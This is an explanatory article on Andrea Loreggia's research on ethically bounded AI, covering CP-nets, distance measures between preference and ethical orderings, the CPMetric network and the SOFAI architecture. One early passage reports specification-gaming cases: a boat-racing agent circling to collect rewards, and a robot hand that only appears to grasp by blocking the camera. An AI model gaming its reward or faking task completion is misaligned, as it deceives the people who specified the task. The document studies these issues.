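# Andrea Loreggia on ethically bounded AI and modelling ethical priorities

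## Andrea Loreggia and the idea of ethically bounded AI

Andrea Loreggia is an Italian computer scientist and an associate professor at the University of Brescia. Loreggia works on preference reasoning, the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how to write down what people want in a form a computer can use. Much of this work belongs to a research programme called ethically bounded AI, which aims to let AI systems pursue preferences or goals only within limits set by ethical priorities. These priorities rank possible decisions by how acceptable they are morally, legally or socially, and come from outside the decision maker's own tastes. Loreggia has written nearly all of this research with others, chiefly Francesca Rossi, Nicholas Mattei and K. Brent Venable, and its positions are joint ones.

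### Career

Loreggia studied computer science at the University of Padova, earning a first degree in 2010, a master's in 2012 and a doctorate in 2016. These dates come from the Università degli Studi di Brescia's *Verbale* (2024), the minutes of the committee that assessed Loreggia for promotion. In 2013, Loreggia spent three months as an intern at IBM Research in New York State and won the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence's prize for the best master's thesis.

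From 2016 to 2019 Loreggia was a postdoctoral researcher at Padova and worked on a project of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that funds research on the risks of powerful technologies. In *Safety Constraints and Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Making Systems*, Rossi described the project's aim as embedding safety constraints, moral values and ethical principles in artificial agents, and in groups where agents and humans decide together. The partners were the philosopher John Tasioulas, the computer scientists Venable and Brian Williams, and Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist who studies moral judgement. Rossi listed "Morality as a distance between preference orderings" as ongoing work, and this phrase closely describes the papers that Loreggia and colleagues later wrote.

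Loreggia then spent 2020 and 2021 as a research associate at the European University Institute in Florence, a period that overlaps with several joint papers on law, and moved to Brescia in 2022 on a fixed-term research contract. On 11 November 2024 the committee unanimously found Loreggia suitable for an associate professorship. It counted 61 publications in the Scopus index, 19 of them in journals, and judged that Loreggia had contributed as much to the joint papers as the coauthors had. By 10 March 2025 the university was using the new title on the flyer for a guest lecture to law students, *Presente e futuro dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2025). The university used the title again a year later for another lecture on the same course, *Ripensare l'Intelligenza Artificiale* (2026), and listed Loreggia in the Department of Information Engineering.

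At Brescia, Loreggia also belongs to the TRustworthy AI Lab (TRAIL). Its founders wanted bioethicists, lawyers, doctors and engineers to work together on preventing harm from AI systems and deciding who pays for it afterwards. *Advancing Trustworthy in AI* (Buzi, Cacace et al., 2025) describes the lab's main method, Z-Inspection, in which a mixed panel works through scenarios of a system's use and looks for ethical, legal and technical weak points. Its examples include BS-Net, a neural network that scores lung damage on chest X-rays. Doctors in Brescia began using BS-Net in December 2020, during the COVID-19 emergency, and the panel assessed it only afterwards. Loreggia is the only one of the paper's eight authors from information engineering. Z-Inspection is quite different from the approach in Loreggia's formal papers, because people examine the system from outside, whereas an ethically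 bounded system would check its own decisions as it made them.

### The problem

Rossi and Mattei (2019) set out the programme in *Building Ethically Bounded AI* using everyday cases. In one, a driver wants to get home as fast as possible, but speed limits and social norms against dangerous driving take priority. In another, a person likes rich food but has a doctor's diet to follow. Both cases involve two rankings of the same options, one based on the person's tastes and the other from a different source, which limits the first. A machine that drives the car or recommends the meal needs both rankings and a way to resolve conflicts between them.

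Rossi and Mattei reject the simplest remedy, which is to write out in advance what the machine must do, because AI systems are most useful on problems for which nobody can write out the procedure. A system that meets situations its designers did not foresee needs freedom to choose how to reach its goal, but it may then choose ways that people would not accept. Rossi and Mattei give examples from a list collected by DeepMind researchers. An agent in a boat-racing game circled, hitting the same reward targets instead of racing. A robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

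These examples differ from the speeding driver. The boat's designers gave it a score that failed to capture what they wanted. A car that speeds because its owner is in a hurry does what its owner wants, but the owner's goal is itself the problem. Better knowledge of the user's preferences would fix only the first kind of fault. Ethically bounded AI offers the same remedy for both, a set of limits separate from the system's goal, but the case for keeping preferences and ethics separate rests mostly on examples like the driver.

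The members of the Future of Life Institute project had already made a similar point about groups. Many collective decision systems aggregate preferences by having each member rank the options and using a voting rule to pick a winner. In *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*, Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016) warned that aggregating preferences alone may produce outcomes that follow no ethical principle or safety constraint. If everyone in the car wants to speed, any reasonable voting rule will choose speeding. The researchers proposed hard constraints for the basic ethical "laws", which an option either satisfies or violates, and softer, ranked constraints that depend on the context. They also acknowledged that a rule such as "don't lie" does not refer to anything a machine can directly detect or do, so the machine must first work out which acts would count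 as lying.

Value alignment, the broader idea behind ethically bounded AI, means making an AI system's decisions agree with human values. Rossi and Mattei describe it as one popular principle within machine ethics, the field that tries to build ethical considerations into machines' decisions. Researchers in this field work top-down, by writing explicit rules, or bottom-up, by giving the machine examples of right and wrong, and some combine the two. Ethically bounded AI is a more modest form of alignment because it only requires the system's choices to stay inside the boundary. The system can still serve the driver's wish to be home early, and it does not have to share the values of its user or anyone else.

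Rossi and Mattei gave one example of each method. The top-down example is Loreggia's work with them and Venable, which expresses both preferences and ethical priorities as logical rules. The bottom-up example, in which Loreggia took no part, is a film recommender for children. A parent marks some films as suitable and others as unsuitable, and the system learns one policy from those examples and another from what the child enjoys. The designer sets how much weight each policy gets, and if the parent's examples get none, there is no ethical boundary. Rossi and Mattei also ask who decides what the ethical principles are when cultures disagree about them and they change over time, which neither method settles.

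Some of the later work concerns how much effort a system should spend on a decision. It borrows psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between System 1, which is fast, automatic and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. A practised driver uses System 1 to brake at a red light and System 2 to plan a route through an unfamiliar city. Loreggia's publication list at the Università degli Studi di Brescia includes two joint papers from 2022 on combining fast and slow thinking in constrained environments, the basis of an architecture called SOFAI.

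### Loreggia's own public statements

Loreggia spoke alone about the ethics of AI, in more general terms than in the papers, at an online seminar on 17 December 2025. The seminar was part of a series on generative AI at Italy's National Institute for Astrophysics (INAF, 2025). Loreggia's slides, *Intelligenza Artificiale e Ricerca. Etica e Diritti tra Innovazione e Responsabilità* (2025), explain how the technology works and then discuss who is responsible for it. Loreggia warned that describing AI in human terms causes misunderstandings, and gave the word "autonomy" as an example. In Greek it means giving laws to oneself, but an AI system needs an input and objectives from someone else, so it is not autonomous in that sense.

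In the legal part of the seminar, Loreggia said that an AI system has no rights or duties under European and Italian law, so responsibility falls on whoever develops, deploys or uses it. Loreggia described the role of ethics as anticipating the law where rules are missing or incomplete. This fits the joint papers fairly well, since they treat ethical priorities as something people supply from outside, which may go beyond what the law already requires. Loreggia also listed persuasion, nudging and influence on people's preferences among the risks of current systems. The last of these is awkward for preference reasoning, because a system can satisfy a preference model perfectly by shaping what its users want and then providing it.

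In a November 2026 interview about teaching, the Giornale di Brescia's *«Intelligenza artificiale?»*, Loreggia called AI's impact on programming "devastating" because it does almost everything, and does it very well, at least for a rough product. Students may use it for projects at home but must explain how and where they did. They still write code on paper in the exam. Loreggia did not mention value alignment by name in the seminar slides, and the joint papers are a better guide to that subject.

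### Conditional preference networks

Most of the formal work uses the conditional preference network, or CP-net, a notation that Craig Boutilier and colleagues described in 2004. CP-nets exist because complete rankings are too long to write down. A decision with twenty yes-or-no features has 1,048,576 possible outcomes, which is too many for a person to rank, but people can say fairly easily what they prefer about one feature at a time.

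In a choice of dinner, the features are the separate choices that make up the meal, here the main course (fish or meat) and the wine (white or red). An outcome fixes a value for every feature, so "fish with white wine" is an outcome but "fish" alone is not. The diner gives a preference for each feature, which may depend on the value of another. For example, the diner may prefer red wine to white when the main course is meat, all else equal. "All else equal" means that the preference applies only to pairs of dinners that differ in nothing but the wine. If dessert were also a feature, this preference would not determine whether the diner would accept a worse dessert to get the red wine.

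Rossi, in *Moral Preferences*, a set of slides from 2016, used a net of this kind. Leaving out one feature for the moment, it consists of these statements:

- Fish over meat.
- With fish, white wine over red.
- With meat, red wine over white.

To get from the statements to a ranking we need one more idea, the worsening flip. This is a change to a single feature, with everything else held fixed, that replaces the preferred value with a less preferred one. One outcome ranks above another if some chain of worsening flips leads from the first down to the second. Starting from fish with white wine, the chain runs through all four outcomes:

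1. Fish, white wine
2. Fish, red wine
3. Meat, red wine
4. Meat, white wine

The first step down changes the wine from white to red, which is worse with fish. The second changes the main course from fish to meat and keeps the red wine. The third changes the wine back to white, which is worse with meat.

The middle of the list may look odd, because fish with the wrong wine ranks above meat with the right one. But the first statement puts fish over meat whatever the wine, so fish ranks higher even when the wine is red. More generally, a feature counts for more than the features that depend on it. A diner who prefers meat to fish when the wine is red needs a different net.

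Rossi's example also included fruit, with peaches preferred to strawberries regardless of the main course and wine. Adding it back gives eight outcomes, some of which can't be compared. Fish with red wine and peaches has better fruit than fish with white wine and strawberries, but worse wine. No chain of worsening flips leads from either to the other, so the pair is incomparable and the net gives only a partial order. Six of the 28 possible pairs are incomparable, including some that most people would find easy to rank. For example, the net does not rank the best main course and wine with strawberries against the worst main course and wine with peaches, because it records which value is better but not by how much.

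Finding the best outcome is much easier than working out the whole ranking, as long as the dependencies form no cycle. The procedure sets each feature after those it depends on, giving it the preferred value in light of the choices already made. The main course comes first, and fish is preferred. White wine is preferred with fish, and peaches are the preferred fruit whatever the other choices. Anyone who starts from a different dinner and makes these same choices in the same order improves the dinner with every change, so all other outcomes rank below this one. With twenty features the procedure takes twenty steps, however many outcomes there are.

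A cycle of dependencies leaves no variable to start from. Suppose the main course also depends on the wine, with fish preferred alongside white and meat alongside red. Then no single change can improve either fish with white or meat with red, and the net doesn't rank either above the other. Other cycles are worse because they produce a circular ranking, in which each dinner is better than the next and the last is better than the first.

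CP-nets can also represent ethical priorities. Greene and colleagues explained CP-nets with the example of preferring to drive slowly rather than fast on a country road. They presented this as a preference, but it could equally be a rule that comes from outside the driver. The hurried driver's own net ranks fast above slow on every road, so the two nets rank the same outcomes in opposite order on the country road. For Rossi and Mattei, the advantage of a shared notation is that a system can compare the two rankings directly and measure how far apart they are, using the distances that Loreggia and colleagues defined.

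## The theory: ethical priorities as orderings, and the distance between them

### Ethical theories in the notation of preferences

In a short workshop paper, *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly*, Loreggia, Rossi and Venable (2017) suggest that CP-nets could represent ethical priorities as well as tastes. They reason that an ethical principle ranks possible decisions by priority, just as a taste does, so the notations computer scientists already use for preferences should work for ethics too. They match several of these notations to families of ethical theories.

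Loreggia and colleagues look to Immanuel Kant for duty-based ethics, which sorts actions into permissible, impermissible and obligatory. Hard constraints can reproduce this sorting. Each constraint allows some combinations of variable values and forbids others, such as high speed on a residential street. An action that breaks any constraint is impermissible, and one that satisfies them all is permissible. If only one action satisfies them all, it is obligatory. Loreggia and colleagues admit that Kant's criteria are far from a list of forbidden combinations, and suggest writing separate constraints for each domain.

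Weighted constraints suit utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total benefit. They attach a penalty to each combination of values, and the machine looks for the action with the lowest total penalty. Fuzzy constraints score each combination from 0 to 1 and rate the action by its lowest score. An action with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.1, so high scores elsewhere cannot make up for a serious fault in one respect.

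Some ethical theories only rank actions, without measuring how much better one is than another. Loreggia and colleagues favour CP-nets for these theories, since CP-nets need no numbers and let priorities depend on context. They think context matters because of how people respond to the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one. People's answers vary with the details of the case, sometimes for no clear reason. A CP-net built to follow these answers would record what people consider ethical, including their inconsistencies.

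An alternative is to train a model on dilemmas and their solutions, but Loreggia and colleagues have two objections to relying on data alone. Such a model may be unable to explain why it judged one action more ethical than another, and its judgments depend on its training examples, which may be biased or too narrow. Written rules also have drawbacks. In *Preferences and Ethical Priorities*, a keynote talk two years later, Rossi and Loreggia (2019) conceded that symbolic methods explain their choices better but perform less well, are less flexible and can't handle problems as large.

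The 2017 paper also notes two weaknesses of CP-nets. First, they cannot express every ordering, whereas soft constraints (the family that includes the weighted and fuzzy kinds) can represent any partial order. For example, a CP-net can rank slow over fast and main roads over side streets, but it cannot express that speed matters more than the choice of road. Second, although finding the best outcome is quick, working out which of two given outcomes is better can take very long. Loreggia and colleagues note that this delay may be unacceptable when an agent has to choose quickly between two options that both have catastrophic effects.

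### A ranking of rankings

A machine that represents a person's preferences and a moral code in the same notation still needs a way to judge the preferences by the code. Loreggia and colleagues take their approach from the economist Amartya Sen, who argued in 1974 that morality requires judgement among preferences. Sen proposed a "metaranking", which is a ranking of rankings. For example, a driver who likes speed and a cautious driver rank possible journeys differently, and a moral code places the cautious driver's ranking higher.

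Sen's idea becomes computable if the machine has a reference "moral CP-net" and orders all other CP-nets by their distance from it. The closer a person's CP-net is to the moral one, the higher the machine ranks that person's preferences. This is narrower than a metaranking in general, because it treats any two sets of preferences at the same distance as equally moral, even if they differ from the moral CP-net in different ways. The ranking also depends on how the machine measures distance.

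The distance between two nets should reflect how far their full rankings disagree. Comparing the nets line by line would measure this poorly, since changing a single statement can reverse the order of many pairs of outcomes or only a few. The 2017 paper left the definition of a suitable distance as an open problem.

### Counting disagreements

Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues (2018), in *On the Distance Between CP-nets*, supplied one. They started from the Kendall tau distance (KTD), a standard measure for complete rankings that counts the pairs of items the rankings put in opposite order. A CP-net usually gives only a partial order, so they needed a rule for pairs that one or both nets leave unranked. Each pair of outcomes adds to the distance as follows:

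- 0 if both nets rank the pair the same way, or neither ranks it
- 1 if the nets rank it in opposite ways
- a penalty *p* if only one of the nets ranks it, where *p* is at least 0.5 and less than 1

The lower limit on *p* ensures that a detour is never shorter than the direct route, a basic property of distances. Two nets that rank a pair in opposite ways are 1 apart on that pair. A detour through a net that leaves the pair unranked has length 2*p*, which would be less than 1 if *p* were below 0.5. The upper limit ensures that, among O-legal nets (those that share one ordering of the features in which no feature depends on a later one), every net has exactly one net farthest from it.

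The total grows with the number of outcomes, so Loreggia and colleagues divide it by the number of pairs that at least one of the nets ranks. The result ranges from 0, for nets that give the same ranking, to 1, for nets that give exactly reversed rankings.

Computing this distance exactly is slow because a decision with twenty yes-or-no features has about 550 billion pairs of outcomes, and deciding whether a net ranks a given pair can require a hard search for a chain of worsening flips. Loreggia and colleagues prove that no method can even check whether the distance is zero for all CP-nets in polynomial time (time that grows only as a fixed power of the size of the nets) unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

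The proof relies on a result about CP-nets in general, but the rest of the paper assumes nets with no cycles and no redundant dependencies. For such nets, Loreggia and colleagues state that the distance is zero only when the dependencies and preference tables are identical, which a computer can check quickly. The difficulty of computing KTD for these nets is therefore a conjecture, as they say in their introduction, and they leave the O-legal case open.

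The difficulty is also partly specific to CP-nets. A lexicographic preference tree, a similar notation, orders features by importance and compares two outcomes by the most important feature on which they differ, as a dictionary orders words by the first letter that differs. It ranks every pair of outcomes. Li and Kazimipour (2018), in *An Efficient Algorithm To Compute Distance Between Lexicographic Preference Trees*, calculate the exact KTD between two such trees without listing the pairs.

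### Two quicker distances

Loreggia and colleagues kept CP-nets and approximated the distance between two nets with two formulas that a computer can calculate from the preference tables alone. For both formulas, the tables are first padded so that each feature depends on the same other features in both nets. If the preferred speed depends on the weather in only one net, the other net's speed preference goes into its table twice, once for good weather and once for bad. The padding leaves the rankings unchanged, and the tables can then be compared row by row. Both formulas assume yes-or-no features.

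O-CPD, which requires O-legal nets, turns each partial order into a complete ranking and takes the KTD between the two. The procedure goes through the features in their shared order. It places every outcome with the preferred value of the first feature above every outcome with the other value, then does the same within each half for the next feature, and so on. This is a dictionary-style ranking of the kind that a lexicographic tree gives. Nobody has to write it out, because the distance follows from the rows that differ:

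$$\text{O-CPD}(A,B)=\frac{\sum_{j} 2^{\,f_j+(m-1)-k_j}}{2^{\,m-1}\,(2^m-1)}$$

Here *m* is the number of features, and the sum runs over the rows *j* that differ between nets *A* and *B*. For the feature that row *j* concerns, *f* is the number of features after it in the shared order and *k* is the number of features it depends on. The denominator is the total number of pairs. The weight of a disagreement about a feature doubles with each additional feature that comes after it.

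I-CPD drops the shared order, so it works for any two nets without cycles. For each differing row, it counts the pairs of outcomes that the row ranks directly, which are those that differ in that one feature and nothing else. It then doubles the count for every feature that directly depends on this one:

$$\text{I-CPD}(A,B)=\frac{\sum_{j} 2^{\,m-1-k_j+s_j}}{\sum_{i} 2^{\,m-1-k_i+s_i}}$$

The new symbol *s* is the number of features that directly depend on a given feature. The sum in the denominator runs over all rows *i*, so that fully reversed nets are at distance 1. The denominator in the paper's printed formula has one term per feature, which gives the same result when all the features are independent but can make the distance greater than 1 when they are not.

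### A driver and an ethical code

In *Metric Learning for Value Alignment*, Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues describe a driver who wants to go as fast as possible and to run over certain small animals, against society's guidelines. A milder example is a driver whose decision has three independent features, in the order speed, braking for animals, and route. The driver prefers fast to slow, braking to not braking, and the main road to the side street. The ethical code ranks the braking and route options the same way but ranks slow above fast.

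The eight outcomes form 28 pairs. Four pairs differ only in speed, and the two nets rank them in opposite orders. Ten more differ in speed and in something else, and only one of the nets ranks each of these. Both nets rank another ten pairs the same way, and neither ranks the last four. With *p* at 0.5, the four pairs ranked in opposite orders add 4 and the ten ranked by only one net add 5. Dividing this total of 9 by the 24 pairs that at least one net ranks gives a KTD of 0.375.

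O-CPD is much higher, at 16/28, or 0.57. The driver's complete ranking has all four fast outcomes above all four slow ones, and the code's ranking has the reverse, so all 16 pairs of a fast and a slow outcome count as full disagreements. I-CPD is 0.33, because it counts only the four pairs that differ in speed alone, out of the 12 that differ in a single feature.

Now suppose the driver accepts the slow speed and disagrees with the code only about the route:

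| The nets disagree only on | KTD | I-CPD | O-CPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 9/24 = 0.375 | 4/12 = 0.33 | 16/28 = 0.57 |
| Route | 9/24 = 0.375 | 4/12 = 0.33 | 4/28 = 0.14 |

KTD and I-CPD give the two disagreements the same value because the features have identical roles in the nets. O-CPD gives them different values only because speed comes first in the list. The features are independent, so nothing in either net supports that order. The designer could equally put the route first, which would swap the two O-CPD values.

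If a system accepts the driver's preferences whenever their distance from the code is below 0.5, whether the car speeds depends on the distance measure. The speeding driver's preferences are close enough under KTD or I-CPD, but too far away under O-CPD unless the designer lists speed later. The penalty *p* also matters, since KTD rises above 0.5 once *p* is greater than 0.8.

### From a distance to a decision

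A system of this kind is what Loreggia and colleagues had in mind. They presented the procedure in *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* (2018) and in a book chapter of the same year, "Value Alignment via Tractable Preference Distance". Rossi and Mattei summarise it, and CartaBinaria's *Lesson 5_Value_Alignment*, a set of student notes on a 2021 lecture about this work, adds some detail about the last step:

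1. Describe the user's preferences in one CP-net and the ethical priorities in another, using the same features.
2. Calculate the distance between the nets and compare it with a threshold, *t1*.
3. If the distance is within *t1*, let the user's first choice stand.
4. If it is greater, go down the user's ranking until a decision is closer than another threshold, *t2*, to the ethically best decision. That decision is the compromise.

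Rossi and Mattei give no value for either threshold and do not define the distance between two single decisions. The simplest candidate is the number of features on which they differ. For the speeding driver, with O-CPD and a *t1* of 0.5, the first choice (fast, braking, main road) fails. The ethically best decision is the same but slow. If *t2* is 1, only an exact match is accepted, and the car drives slowly. If *t2* is 3, the search can stop at "fast, braking, side street", which differs from the ethical best in two features. The car still speeds, and it now takes a road that both the driver and the code rank lower. The procedure therefore needs a better measure than a count of features to be safe.

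The longer abstract of the 2018 paper reports an experiment in which following the ethical principles did not significantly lower the quality of decisions, as judged by the user's own preferences. This result is encouraging for users, but it does not measure how ethical the compromises were.

In the 2016 slides, Rossi had sketched a stricter method that merges the two CP-nets and gives the moral order priority, so that preferences decide only where they are consistent with the ethical theory. Under that rule the car would always drive slowly. But this code ranks the values of all three features, so the driver's preferences would never decide anything. The thresholds leave the user more freedom by tolerating some conflict. *Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* states that principles should override preferences when the two conflict, but in the procedure they do so only when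 the conflict, measured over the whole ranking, is large enough.

### Who writes the ethical net

Because the two nets are separate, different people can supply them, which Rossi and Loreggia count as an advantage. In *Metric Learning for Value Alignment*, the ethical net represents society and the other represents the individual user. In *Modeling and Reasoning with Preferences and Ethical Priorities in AI Systems*, Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues take the principles a human would follow as the standard, but people follow different principles. Rossi and Mattei leave the choice open but say that affected users and communities should have a voice, along with consumer associations, civil society groups and policy makers.

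*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) gives a similar answer as part of a broader argument against defining human values through preferences. It proposes that AI systems follow standards that suit their social roles and that all relevant stakeholders have negotiated. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, also questions whether a machine aligned with preferences is aligned with values. These criticisms only partly apply to Loreggia's work, because a committee could negotiate the ethical net instead of basing it on anybody's tastes. *How to model contrary-to-duty with GCP-nets* applies a generalised form of the CP-net to norms, ranking situations in which people respect more of the rules above those in which they break some. Whether it represents tastes or norms, a net records the order of the options but not the reasons for it, which people may need when they argue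 over a hard case.

Ali, Ogundare and colleagues (2025), in *Approximation Ratio for Preference Aggregation Using Tree CP-Nets*, study how to combine nets from several stakeholders into the single net that disagrees least with all of them. They count disagreements only on pairs that differ in one feature, which avoids the computation KTD requires, but finding the best net can still take exponential time because the net itself may be exponentially large. A simple shortcut is to pick, for each feature, the submitted preference table that disagrees least with the rest. Ali and colleagues prove that when no feature depends on more than one other, the shortcut's total disagreement is at most a third above the minimum. In general, it is guaranteed only to be at most double the minimum. A net that disagrees little with everyone's submission can still be ethically wrong.

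### What a small distance can hide

The thresholds, like the ethical net, raise the question of who should decide, and Rossi and Mattei answer it less fully here. They observe that what counts as "close enough" depends on the threshold, but they do not propose who should set it. The driver's case also showed that a cut-off of 0.5 can be strict or lenient, depending on the measure and the order of the features. Whoever picks those technical settings is therefore making part of the ethical decision, possibly without noticing.

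A more serious problem is that a distance adds up disagreements without regard to how much they matter. If the driver agreed with the code about speed and route but preferred not to brake for animals, KTD would be 0.375, the same as for the harmless disagreement over the route. With more features, the violation can barely affect the distance. If there are ten independent features and the nets disagree on one, I-CPD is 0.1, and O-CPD is 1/1023 when that feature comes last. KTD is higher, at about 0.25, but still well below a cut-off of 0.5, so step 3 would let the driver's first choice stand without examining it.

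The designer could guard against this by checking the chosen decision as well as the distance between the nets. Loreggia's collaborators had described two kinds of constraint that could be used for this check. The plan by Greene, Rossi and colleagues included hard constraints for basic ethical laws, which a system could apply before measuring any distance. The fuzzy constraints in *Modelling Ethical Theories Compactly* would also work, because they rate an action by its worst feature. Rossi and Mattei include neither in their account of the procedure, although they acknowledge that CP-nets have limited expressive power and ask whether more expressive logics could replace them.

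Other researchers have worked on parts of the problem. *Constrained CP-nets Similarity* (Alkhiri and Mouhoub, 2022) builds on the 2018 distance to compare CP-nets with hard constraints. *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements* (George and Ozaki, 2025) uses logic to find a middle ground between stakeholders who disagree about cases such as whom to save in a trolley problem. It draws on hierarchical and lexicographic models, in which some features matter more than others. A code in that form could rank braking for animals above any choice of route, which a CP-net with independent features cannot do.

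## Computer experiments: estimating distances and choosing when to deliberate

### How well the quick distances work

O-CPD and I-CPD are useful only if they are much faster than KTD and usually agree with it. Loreggia and colleagues tested them in *On the Distance Between CP-nets*. They lacked real data on people's preferences, so they generated CP-nets at random, 1,000 for each number of yes-or-no features from two to nine. They set the penalty *p* to 0.5 and compared both distances with the exact KTD.

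With nine features, KTD took nearly 33 seconds (about 32,929 milliseconds) for a pair of nets, while the quick distances took about 27 milliseconds. KTD was faster for the smallest nets because O-CPD has to pad the preference tables first.

To test accuracy, Loreggia and colleagues took three nets at a time and used each measure to judge which of two was closer to the third. On O-legal nets, O-CPD disagreed with KTD in about 9% of cases and I-CPD in about 13%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. These rates stayed fairly steady as the nets grew. Two simpler measures, which only check which rows of the preference tables match, did worse, so the weights that O-CPD and I-CPD give to different rows improve accuracy.

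Loreggia and colleagues also report that the quick distances are on average within 10% of KTD. This average can understate the size of the errors, because their formula keeps the sign of each error and an overestimate for one pair of nets cancels an underestimate for another. Individual errors can be much larger, as with the driver who disagrees with the ethical code only about speed, for whom O-CPD is about 50% too high.

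The driver's nets are hard for O-CPD because their features are independent. Loreggia and colleagues prove that such nets leave the most pairs of outcomes unranked, and the quick distances make their errors on those pairs. Random generation almost never produces such nets, since only 16 of the 481,776 possible nets with four features have no dependencies. Real users may well include few dependencies when they write down their preferences, so their error rates could be higher than those in the tests.

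*Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* reports an experiment that found no significant loss of decision quality for the user. This result is harder to assess, as the abstract by Loreggia and colleagues does not quantify the loss. The procedure helps to keep the loss small because it stops at the first acceptable option in the user's ranking. The loss also depends on how often people's preferences conflict with the ethical code. For example, a driver whose favourite options are all dangerous would have to give up a lot.

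### CPMetric: learning the distance from examples

The quick distances still take longer to calculate as nets grow. In *CPMETRIC*, Loreggia, Rossi and colleagues (2018) instead trained a neural network to estimate KTD from examples.

A neural network needs numbers as input, so the researchers turned each CP-net into two tables. The first records which features depend on which others. The researchers rescaled it into a form that networks handle better. The second has a row for each feature and a column for every combination of values of the other features. Each cell gives the feature's preferred value for that combination. For the dinner with a main course, wine and fruit, this table has three rows and four columns. The wine row has "white" in the two columns with fish and "red" in the two with meat.

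This encoding gives up the main advantage of CP-nets, their short length. Each extra feature doubles the number of columns. A net with seven features, the largest size in the experiments, needs 448 cells in the second table, and a net with twenty would need more than ten million.

CPMetric has two encoders of the same design, one for each net, which is why it is called a "siamese network". Each encoder condenses its net into a short list of numbers. Further layers combine the two lists and estimate the distance between the nets.

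For each size from three to seven features, Loreggia and colleagues generated random nets and kept a tenth of them for testing. They calculated the exact KTD between pairs of the remaining nets, trained the network to reproduce it, and repeated this with ten different splits. For nets with more than three features, each size had about 800,000 training examples. In two of the three versions of the network, they first trained the encoders to compress and reconstruct CP-nets, so that the encoders produced useful summaries before they were trained on distances.

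A follow-up paper, *Metric Learning for Value Alignment*, tested the network on the kind of comparison that Loreggia and colleagues consider necessary for value alignment. One CP-net represents the user's preferences, another the ethical priorities and a third a possible course of action. The system has to determine whether the preferences or the priorities are closer to the course of action. The table gives the accuracy of the version that compresses both parts of a CP-net together, and the timings for a version with pre-trained encoders.

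| | CPMetric | I-CPD |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error in distance, 4 features | 0.024 | 0.053 |
| Mean error in distance, 7 features | 0.025 | 0.037 |
| Correct comparisons, 4 features | 91.8% | 92.9% |
| Correct comparisons, 7 features | 85.1% | 89.9% |
| Time, 4 features | 0.098 ms | 1.09 ms |
| Time, 7 features | 0.138 ms | 4.65 ms |

CPMetric was faster and estimated the distance more accurately, but it was worse at identifying which net was closer. Loreggia and colleagues suggest that this is due to the direction of its errors. Suppose the course of action is 0.40 from the user's preferences and 0.42 from the ethical priorities. If CPMetric estimates 0.42 and 0.40, each estimate is off by only 0.02, but it wrongly identifies the ethical priorities as closer. A method that overestimates both distances by 0.05 is less accurate but still gets the comparison right. They trained the network to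 make its errors small, which doesn't make the errors fall in the same direction. They propose trying other training objectives to see whether this is the cause.

CPMetric's lead in estimating distances also shrank as the nets grew. In the easier task of placing the distance in one of ten equal intervals, the lead had almost disappeared for nets with seven features, where both methods were off by about a third of an interval on average.

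The random nets make the average error hard to interpret, too. Distances between them cluster around the middle of the range, so a network can get a fairly low average error by predicting values near the middle. The training data also include few very small distances, which occur when a user's preferences nearly match the ethical code. The researchers tried training on a more even spread of distances, but the results were much worse.

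The better method depends on the step. CPMetric's smaller average error is an advantage in the first step of the alignment procedure, which compares a distance with a threshold. I-CPD is better for deciding which of two nets is closer, unless speed matters a great deal. A car making one decision can easily spare 4.65 ms. A service comparing each user with thousands of others might prefer CPMetric, even though it makes more mistakes. Loreggia is the first author of all these papers on distances, and none of them tests the methods on nets that describe real people.

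### From a keynote to an architecture

In the distance papers, preferences and ethical priorities take the same form. In their 2019 keynote paper, Rossi and Loreggia considered handling the two with different techniques. They drew on Kahneman's account of fast and slow thinking. As they describe it, System 2 also checks the ethical behaviour of System 1. By analogy, a machine could use machine learning for preferences and symbolic logic for ethics.

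The logical part would make every decision at first. The learning part would train on those decisions and take over as cases became familiar, much as people no longer need to think about how to read once they have practised enough. Rossi and Loreggia posed this as a question for researchers and did not work out a design. They also asked whether a machine with enough memory and computing power would still need slow thinking once it had collected enough examples.

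The later architecture, SOFAI, keeps the division between fast and slow but does not assign ethics to the slow part. Bergamaschi Ganapini, Loreggia and colleagues (2021) described it briefly in *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*. Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2022) then built and tested a version in *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation*. Marianna Bergamaschi Ganapini is the first author of both papers, and Loreggia is a coauthor of both.

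SOFAI deals with a problem as follows:

1. A fast solver proposes a solution based on past experience and states how confident it is.
2. A supervising module makes a quick check. It accepts the proposal if the system has enough experience of the situation, is doing about as well as usual and has enough confidence in the answer.
3. If the proposal fails this check, the module estimates how much better the slow solver's answer would be and how much time it would take.
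4. If the expected improvement justifies the time, the slow solver works on the problem. Otherwise the fast solver's proposal stands.
5. The system records what happened, for use in later decisions.

The researchers call the supervising module "metacognitive" because it monitors the system's own reasoning. It can use three models: one of the system itself, containing past decisions and their results; one of the world, covering the environment and the expected tasks; and one of other agents' knowledge and beliefs. The fast solver always runs first, and the slow solver runs only when the module activates it. The slow solver is not always better, since the fast solver can become good enough at a task with experience.

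### Finding a path through a grid

Ganapini and colleagues tested SOFAI on nine-by-nine grids. An agent had to get from a starting cell to a goal by moving between neighbouring cells. It lost 4 points for each move and gained 10 for reaching the goal. It lost 50 points whenever it broke a constraint by making a forbidden move, entering a forbidden cell or entering a cell of a forbidden colour. One move in ten failed and could take the agent to a random neighbouring cell. The researchers generated ten grids, and each system produced 1,000 paths on each.

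The fast solver chose the move that had worked best in the past, taking into account how reliable that experience was. The slow solver used multi-alternative decision field theory (MDFT), a psychological model of how people choose. In MDFT, attention shifts between considerations, such as reaching the goal and avoiding penalties. Support for each option builds up over time, and the option with the most support is selected.

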